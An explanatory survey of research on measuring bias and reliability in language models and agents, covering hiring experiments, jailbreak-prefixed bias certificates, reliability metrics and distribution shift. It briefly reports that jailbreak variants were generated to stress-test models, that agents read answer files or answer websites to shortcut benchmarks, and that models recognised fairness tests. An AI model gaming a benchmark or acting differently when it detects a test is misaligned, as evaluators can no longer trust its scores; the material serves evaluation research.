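Names can also be too weak a signal to reveal bias, because a model may not respond to a name but still respond to other clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed people's demographic identity after the identifying details had been removed. An employer therefore can't assume that deleting names before screening stops a model from responding to race.

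### Hiring experiments on recent models

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models they tested to favor White names. Every later model either favored Black names or showed no clear gap. The table gives some of their results in percentage points.

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favoring White names | 1.92, favoring men |
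| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favoring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favoring Black names | 2.12, favoring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favoring Black names | 0.18, favoring women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, favoring Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The two smallest gaps in the table, 0.18 and 0.37 points, are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap in the study, 3.01 points in favor of Black names, was in the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

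Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the training methods themselves. The comparison with human employers also needs care. The 50% difference in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found was a gap of only 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants got a callback. If a model accepts 56% of candidates, the same gap is a difference of about 6%.

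Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. For each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between racial groups in advance, and none showed a significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the interval included zero.

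A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the medical rankings. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero, so the test could have missed small gaps.

Their results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who found a gap of about one point in Qwen3.5-397B, a model both teams tested. A gap that size in one of five models would change the average by only 0.2 points.

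The experiment also exposed a weakness in tests whose purpose is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile under names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them as equal. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore could not learn from these comparisons how a model would rank real candidates. They got usable rankings by also varying the candidates' qualifications, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at each level. The models then called the request a fairness test only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any racial difference the researchers measured, although the data were too imprecise to show that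 it helped more.

An average gap near zero can also hide harmful instability. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) studied a system in which one model summarizes résumés and another uses the summaries to decide. It analyzed nearly a million summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism did, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently hurting one group. An audit that reports only the average gap could miss that individual candidates would gain or lose a job opportunity because of their names.

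### Adding realistic context

The prompts in these tests are much shorter than those an employer might use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that matters. They took just over 100 real résumés from people in information technology, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

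With simple prompts, the models looked fair. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. In every case, the models favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

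Karvonen and Marks tested whether Meta's language about diversity explained the gaps by removing it, and the gaps stayed about the same. The same pattern appeared with material from General Motors and Palantir. Other changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

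The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned either. In one example, it accepted a Black woman and rejected a White man with the same résumé, describing the military background as transferable experience for her and a possible poor fit for him. An employer who reads these explanations one at a time would have no reason to suspect bias.

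Part of the difference between simple and realistic prompts may come from how selective the models were. With simple prompts, the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few borderline candidates, the ones for whom a name is most likely to matter. With realistic prompts, Mistral accepted only 40%, but Gemma-3 27B still accepted 83%, so selectivity is probably not the whole explanation.

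Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction u associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model was reading a résumé, they changed each activation v to

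v − (v·u − m) × u,

where v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups. After this change, every candidate is at the same neutral point on that scale.

The remedy reduced all gaps to under 2.5 points and most to under 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with membership in an alumni network from a historically Black college or a mostly White one. They had found the direction using a separate set of artificial texts, so this is good evidence that it captures something more general than names.

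The remedy lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.5 points or less in two models but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, the same model's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, probably more than was needed to close the gaps. An employer that adopted the remedy would need to check whether the model still chose qualified people. The remedy requires access to a model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't apply it.

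The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may behave better. But Vohra and Ravikiran's null result came from minimal prompts, the condition in which Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias. It therefore doesn't establish that current models would remain fair when given a company's full hiring instructions.

### Short bias tests and everyday writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests with tasks people might actually give a chatbot. In one short test, the model has to identify whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another measures whether the model is more likely to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, each about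 someone in one of 40 occupations. The researchers then counted the male and female pronouns in these texts.

They applied three measures of bias to seven models from two families. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine combinations of task and measure, when choosing one of the three models at random would identify the least biased in three of nine on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories did little to predict low bias in language exercises. Seven old models and one type of stereotype are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the hiring results of Karvonen and Marks suggest the same conclusion.

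All these tests concern people whom a model judges or describes. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines fairness toward the user. More people may use chatbots to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. Differences too subtle for any one user to notice could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users. If users' names made one answer in 1,000 worse, and each user asked one question, hundreds of thousands of answers would be worse. A test of 1,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of including no such answer, so evaluators need very large samples to study this kind of bias.

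### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

An evaluator can put a statistical guarantee on a bias test by drawing the prompts at random from a stated distribution. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, do this with a method called LLMCert-B:

1. Take a pair of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession.
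2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
3. Collect the model's responses and have an automated detector decide whether they show bias.
4. Repeat with 50 independently drawn prefixes, and compute a 95% binomial interval for the probability of unbiased responses.

Even a model with 50 unbiased results gets an interval of only 93% to 100%.

Some prefixes were random strings, and others were variations on jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. To make these variations, the program inserted instructions from other jailbreaks into a well-known one and randomly changed some of its words. The table shows results for 250 sentences about professions, with the lower and upper bounds averaged over the 250 certificates.

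| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Average bounds, varied jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |

GPT-4 did almost perfectly with the original jailbreak, but variations of it produced noticeably more bias. A test with a fixed list of prompts would have missed this.

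The interval covers only the uncertainty from drawing 50 prefixes, not errors by the bias detector, which agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases. The detector also counted refusals to answer as unbiased, so a model could get a high score by being unhelpful. With 250 separate certificates at 95% confidence, about a dozen could be wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to the chosen distribution. It is an average over prefixes, weighted by how often the program generates each one, and few real users begin a request with a scrambled jailbreak. A new jailbreak, a different sentence or the same prefixes in different proportions could give another result. The 80% to 96% for GPT-4 is therefore not a guarantee about its behavior in a hiring department.

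*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining distributions of prompts and drawing independent samples from them. A written definition at least lets outsiders see what a certificate covers and argue about whether it is relevant. An employer could define a distribution using its own job ads, instructions and past résumés. A certificate for that distribution would be far more useful to the employer, but the employer would need a new one if it changed its instructions or began to attract different applicants.

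### When groups should get different answers

Every matched-pair test described so far assumes that the model should treat both groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. If a shop bans headwear, for example, US law may require an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 existing fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

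"Fairness through Difference Awareness" (Wang et al., 2025) introduces eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half, the right answer treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions in the first half divided by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions the model makes in the second half. For example, a model that makes 600 correct distinctions in the first half and 200 unwarranted ones in the second scores 600/1,000, or 60%, on difference awareness and 600/800, or 75%, on contextual awareness.

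Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on established fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, and some models then wrongly answered factual questions they had previously got right, such as whether women were overrepresented in an occupation. When prompts encouraged models to notice differences, the models also made more distinctions where none were warranted.

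The case for difference awareness is strongest on questions of fact and law, which make up four of the eight benchmarks. The other four depend on values. One is about whether there should be greater efforts to recruit certain groups into an occupation, and another is about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. People who reject the benchmark's answers would not consider a low score a defect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

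The case for equal treatment is strongest in decisions about individuals. Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring system that favors either group fails a basic requirement of fairness. Equal treatment is also easier to test, and US law generally forbids employers to consider race. Even someone who supports preferences for disadvantaged groups, and so might welcome a gap in favor of Black candidates, has reason to object to the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. No employer had chosen those gaps, and they appeared and disappeared with small changes to the prompt.

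A model that ignores relevant differences may still be able to identify them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Separating the two steps significantly improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If this holds in practice, a developer could keep separate lists of questions that call for equal answers and questions that call for different ones, and run matched-pair tests on both.

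## Experiments on reliability: repeated runs, rewordings and faults

Reliability experiments follow the same logic as matched-pair tests, but they measure whether the system still succeeds when the evaluator repeats a task unchanged, rewords the request, or makes one of the system's tools fail.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a system attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k are

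pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Pass@k is the share of these choices that include at least one success, and pass^k is the share that consist entirely of successes.

A system that answers a prompt correctly in five of six attempts has a pass@4 of 1, because any four of the six attempts include at least one success. Its pass^4 is 1/3, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the failure. If the system does equally well on four related prompts, the chance that it answers all four correctly four times each is (1/3)^4, or about 1%, although it is right 83% of the time on a single try.

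Raising the success rate to the fourth power, which gives 48% here, overestimates pass^4 on average, because chance variation in the measured rate inflates its fourth power. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low. The formulas above avoid this bias, but their estimates are coarse for a single task. With six attempts, the pass^4 estimate can only be 0%, 7%, 33% or 100%, so these estimates are useful mainly when averaged over many tasks.

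Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get every case right. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline, while another language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if its replies contain the required information and the database ends up in the one correct state.

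GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight tries, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks and passed the rest. So GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably and was erratic on many others.

Repeated runs can also help a developer decide what to fix. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares tasks that an agent always, sometimes or never completes. On tasks they sometimes completed, agents tended to drift from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared. Keeping the agent to that sequence could help with those tasks, but probably not with tasks it always fails.

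### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or the layout of a picture.

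The models answered every question six times without tools. The main measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family. It estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right, four for each question.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
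| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Small differences grow quickly under this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on sixteen. Some of the difference comes from refusals, which count as failures. If refusals and answers cut off by a length limit counted as correct, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

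Every model got at least one of the sixteen answers right in at least 98.5% of families. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, but their evidence does not fully support this. A family counts if the model gets any of the four questions right once, even if it never gets the others right. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

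The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, varied little between runs. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly in at least one of four runs (pass@4) and 97.5% correctly in all four (pass^4), so nearly all its failures were on the same few questions. A user who knew which kinds of question these were could avoid them.

Some variants were also harder than others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. Family pass^4 therefore reflects how many different questions a model can answer, as well as whether rewording a question causes it to fail.

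Most of the errors involved images. Two language models classified the wrong answers by cause, and each put nearly three-quarters down to misperception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Since 58% of the questions include an image, a benchmark with more text-only questions would probably produce higher scores. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions. They answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, using pen and paper. Nobody measured how often one person would be right sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with 92.4%.

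More reasoning before answering helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. On mathematical and algorithmic questions it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The setting can also reverse a ranking. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3%, below Gemini 4 Neon's 86.8%. A reliability claim therefore has to include the effort setting as well as the model version.

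### Questions that earlier models got wrong

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel had five models at first and later seven. If they had started with 1,000 easy questions and kept 50, a new model that got 5 of those 50 wrong, and 5 of the other 950, would have an error rate of 10% on the benchmark and 1% on the full set. A business therefore can't tell from the scores how often a model will make mistakes on the business's own routine questions, where errors are probably much rarer.

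Selecting questions this way makes sense because, with a 1% error rate, a random sample of 544 easy questions would contain only five or six errors, too few to compare models or study what goes wrong.

But the selection also affects comparisons between models. The questions were chosen partly because models on the panel had failed them, so those models look worse beside newer models than they would on fresh questions. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main ranking came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which makes comparisons among those 16 fairer. Even so, the full panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the questions may be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which came first, second and fourth.

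### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on longer tasks from two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. They used 26 airline tasks from the second, τ-bench, and left out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them.

The researchers ran each task five times, then ran it again under changed conditions. They reworded each instruction in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations that real users might type. They injected faults into 20% of tool calls, including timeouts, server errors and incomplete data. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and used a language model to check the agent's actions for rule violations.

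| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains under tool faults, format changes and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures), and a score that combines the two |
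| Safety | How many tasks involve no violation, and how serious the violations are |

For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Four outside readers spotted an error in an early version of the formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected version still scores erratic agents slightly too high. With five runs, an agent that is equally likely to succeed or fail each time gets 0.2 on average, because chance sometimes produces four or five identical results.

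Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 72% gives a robustness of 0.9. The ratio can miss instability, because it stays at 1 if a rewording makes the system fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

The combined measure of predictability, called the Brier score, is

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²,

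where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent with 90% confidence gets 0.99 on a task it completes and 0.19 on a task it fails.

The results varied by dimension. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice on every model where this was possible. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

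Most agents coped well with faults and format changes, while rewordings caused large drops for some, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but their fault test may have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. If the software worked that way, agents saw an error in about 2% of calls.

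Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate than that of earlier models. Their confidence scores also distinguished failed tasks from successful ones better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Rule violations became rarer, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, ran each with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and chose metrics that other researchers might not. Turning off random word choice may also have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and rerunning the same tasks does little to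 reduce it.

### Small gains or large ones

Kelly and colleagues' results suggest much faster progress. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in Rabanser and colleagues' study, scored 51.7% on family pass^4, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.6% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%.

The dates explain much of the disagreement. The newest model in the agent study came out in May 2026, before the models with the highest scores on *Humanity's First Exam*, so the agent study can't rule out a jump in the second half of the year.

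The two studies also define reliability differently. Family pass^4 depends on accuracy and compounds it over sixteen tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from 13 points on a single try to 41. Outcome consistency doesn't require accuracy, and an agent that always fails gets full marks. Kelly and colleagues' data also show a gain in consistency, however. On single questions, the difference between pass@4 and pass^4, which reflects only questions answered correctly on some tries but not others, was 10.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

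The choice of questions probably exaggerates the gain, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both on the panel. But it is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, from the same older group, were not on the panel and got 54.2% and 47.3%.

The claim that reliability gains in the agent study were small is also debatable. From the least to the most reliable agent in Princeton University's table, accuracy rises from 17% to 75% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These increases close about 70% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw figures. The evidence of stagnation is stronger for GAIA alone, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

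The tasks probably matter too. A question about one picture gives a model few chances to make a mistake, whereas an agent on GAIA may take dozens of steps through web pages that change. Neither study ran the newest models repeatedly on long tasks, so it is unknown how far their gains on short questions carry over to agents.

### Whether capability is enough

Two agents can be equally accurate even if one is steady and the other erratic, so measuring accuracy alone can miss this difference. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be consistent, which could be a reason for developers to pursue only capability. But they reply that real agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve.

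For consistency, the objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.92 at 98%. Agents with the same accuracy can differ more over long sequences of runs. At 98% accuracy, the average chance of sixteen successes in a row on a task is 72% if all tasks are equally likely to fail, and 98% if the same tasks always fail.

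Accuracy and reliability are also closely linked in the data. The six agents with the highest overall reliability in the Princeton table are also the six most accurate. Part of this link comes from how the metrics are defined. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score would rise with accuracy even though its confidence carries no information.

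Accuracy under normal conditions sets no such minimum for robustness or for discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its incorrect ones. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents repeatedly on 39 tasks that required reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and 93% of the runs succeeded. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as the objection predicts. But the agents' stated confidence averaged only 32% and was no better than guessing at separating correct results from incorrect ones. An employer who had people check only the low-confidence results would waste most of that effort on correct results and still miss errors.

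Improving a model on one metric may not improve it on another. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford project that evaluated more than 500 image classifiers for animal species, cancer and land use. The researchers measured accuracy on familiar images and on slightly different ones, detection of very unfamiliar images, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering. Nearly all the changes they made to training improved only one of these.

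The main exception was starting from a model pretrained on a large, general dataset, which improved several metrics but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. Today's language models all start that way, so their metrics may be more closely linked. The agent results cast some doubt on this, since calibration improved on GAIA but discrimination did not.

An overall score can hide a weakness that matters for a particular use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each metric separately and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs. Setting the minimums in advance prevents a developer from choosing them after seeing the scores.

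### From a benchmark score to a claim

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53% came with any evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 17% used random sampling for at least some of their questions.

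The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. Practice may also have improved since 2024. *Humanity's First Exam* follows several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations, such as reporting confidence intervals and analyzing errors. But its questions are not a random sample of what people ask, so a binomial bound on its scores would not apply to everyday use.

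Some benchmark flaws become apparent only when agents are good enough to exploit them. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the 45 tasks of their original benchmark, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. The Princeton team found that its GAIA agents had access to a file with the correct answers and often went directly to websites that publish them. The team has since blocked access to both. An agent that looks up answers can be very consistent, but its score doesn't show how well it will do on tasks where it can't look them up.

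A score also depends on the scaffold, so a claim that names only the model is incomplete. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, at the same effort setting.

### Changes nobody injected

A perturbation test directly supports claims only about the changes it includes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that their test left out reorganized databases, new versions of software interfaces and changed document layouts. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of faults in agents' tool actions, likewise reports that it injected faults only at declared points, in one system running on a single computer.

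Changes can also occur together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, rewordings and faults in one grid, which can reveal failures that no single change would cause. Its experiments used only 20 tasks and two runs per combination, too few to measure such effects well.

Failures in these tests are easier to generalize than successes. If a reworded request makes an agent book the wrong flight, the agent has that weakness wherever people use it. A high score may only mean that the test rarely included the faults the agent can't handle. In the mix of faults Rabanser and colleagues used, 30% were timeouts and 3% were malformed responses. An agent that failed only on malformed responses would handle 97% of these faults, but it could fail every time after a supplier changed its data format. Results for each fault type would let a buyer recalculate the score for the mix of faults in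 its own systems.

An evaluator could learn about changes that are not on the list by keeping some fault types secret while the developer works on the others. If the agent also gets better at handling the secret ones, that is some evidence of a general ability to recover. Nadgir and colleagues tested a change of this sort with 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, fields that the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve agents completed between 84% and 100% of them. This is encouraging, but with 19 tasks even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%. The researchers could also foresee a change to a new field of study.

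## The same model compared across places and years

An evaluator can use the differences that already exist between hospitals, states and years instead of injecting artificial changes. The evaluator freezes a model after training, runs it on cases from another place or a later date, and compares its predictions with the actual outcomes. This tests many changes at once, including some that nobody would have thought to inject.

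### Splitting a change into parts

A developer can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone what caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. If only the mix of inputs changed, reweighting the old data may help. If the relation between features and outcomes changed, the developer needs outcome data from the new place.

Suppose a model sees only whether a person is under or over 40, with these invented results:

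| | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Share under 40 | 75% | 25% |
| Error rate, under 40 | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate, over 40 | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 15% | 35% |

To split the 20-point increase, an evaluator can construct a shared population made up of the kinds of people found at both sites. Each kind of person x gets a weight proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of such people at the old and new sites. Here the two age groups get equal weight. The comparison then has three steps:

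1. Change the old site's age mix to the shared mix, keeping the old error rates. The overall error rate rises from 15% to 20%.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new error rates. The overall rate rises from 20% to 30%.
3. Change the shared mix to the new site's mix. The overall rate rises from 30% to 35%.

The first and third steps come from the change in inputs and together account for 10 points. The second step accounts for the other 10 and comes from a change in the relation between features and outcomes, because a frozen model's error rate for people with identical features can change only if their outcomes change. Real records have many features, so evaluators estimate the weights by training a classifier to predict which site a case came from.

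People of a kind found at only one site get no weight in the shared population. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a change in the relation is undefined for them, and proposes a replacement that evaluators can estimate from samples.

Prevalence is not a third part to add to the other two. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives two equivalent ways to describe a population:

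P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

A difference between two places or years can be described in two ways. The first uses the mix of inputs and the relation between features and outcomes. The second uses the prevalence of the outcome and the features typical of cases with and without it. Suppose 80% of infected patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the chance that a patient with a fever is infected rises from 31% to 63%. Both parts of the first description have then changed, although only prevalence changed in the second. A difference attributed to the relation between features and outcomes may therefore be due to a change in prevalence.

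### Income predictions in different states

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built census datasets that made such comparisons easy. More than 300 papers on fairness had relied on a single dataset from 1994, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only about one in nine women and one in eight Black people in it earned that much, so a model could be right about most of them by always predicting a low income. A simple model was 85% accurate overall but 91% for Black people and 93% for women, an unusual pattern for groups that have faced discrimination.

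The new datasets cover five tasks, including predicting income, employment and public health insurance coverage. Each task has separate data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues trained income models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Both accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates between racial groups could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained could still show a gap in other states.

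Results were much steadier over time. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its demographic parity gap hardly changed. Ding and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The gap may have stayed stable partly because a fixed model's acceptance rates depend only on people's features. If each group's education, occupations and working hours change slowly, the gap will stay about the same even if wages rise and more people earn over $50,000. This can't be the whole explanation, since the team reports similar results for other fairness criteria. The test was also mild, because the economy grew steadily over those four years.

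The team then compared adjusting one national model with adjusting a separate model for each state. Both nearly eliminated the national gap between White and Black people, which had been about 17 points. The separate models were slightly more accurate (80.2% versus 79.2%). Even when the national gap is near zero, individual states can have gaps in opposite directions, so a Louisiana agency can't infer its own gap from a claim of demographic parity "in the United States".

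### What usually changes

Ding and colleagues showed that results vary between states but did not separate the causes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the shared-population method to separate the causes in census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of places or dates between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, more than half of the drop came from a change in the relation between features and outcomes (they give the share as 80% in the paper's introduction).

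A model that Liu and colleagues trained on Californian data to predict income lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. The relation between the model's input features and income differed most for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason for such changes. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's pay, including the state of the local economy, whereas a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it.

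This is a problem for reweighting and other methods that assume covariate shift. But the team counted only large drops, in a handful of datasets, so 87% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary deployments. The method also can't distinguish a changed relation from a change in prevalence.

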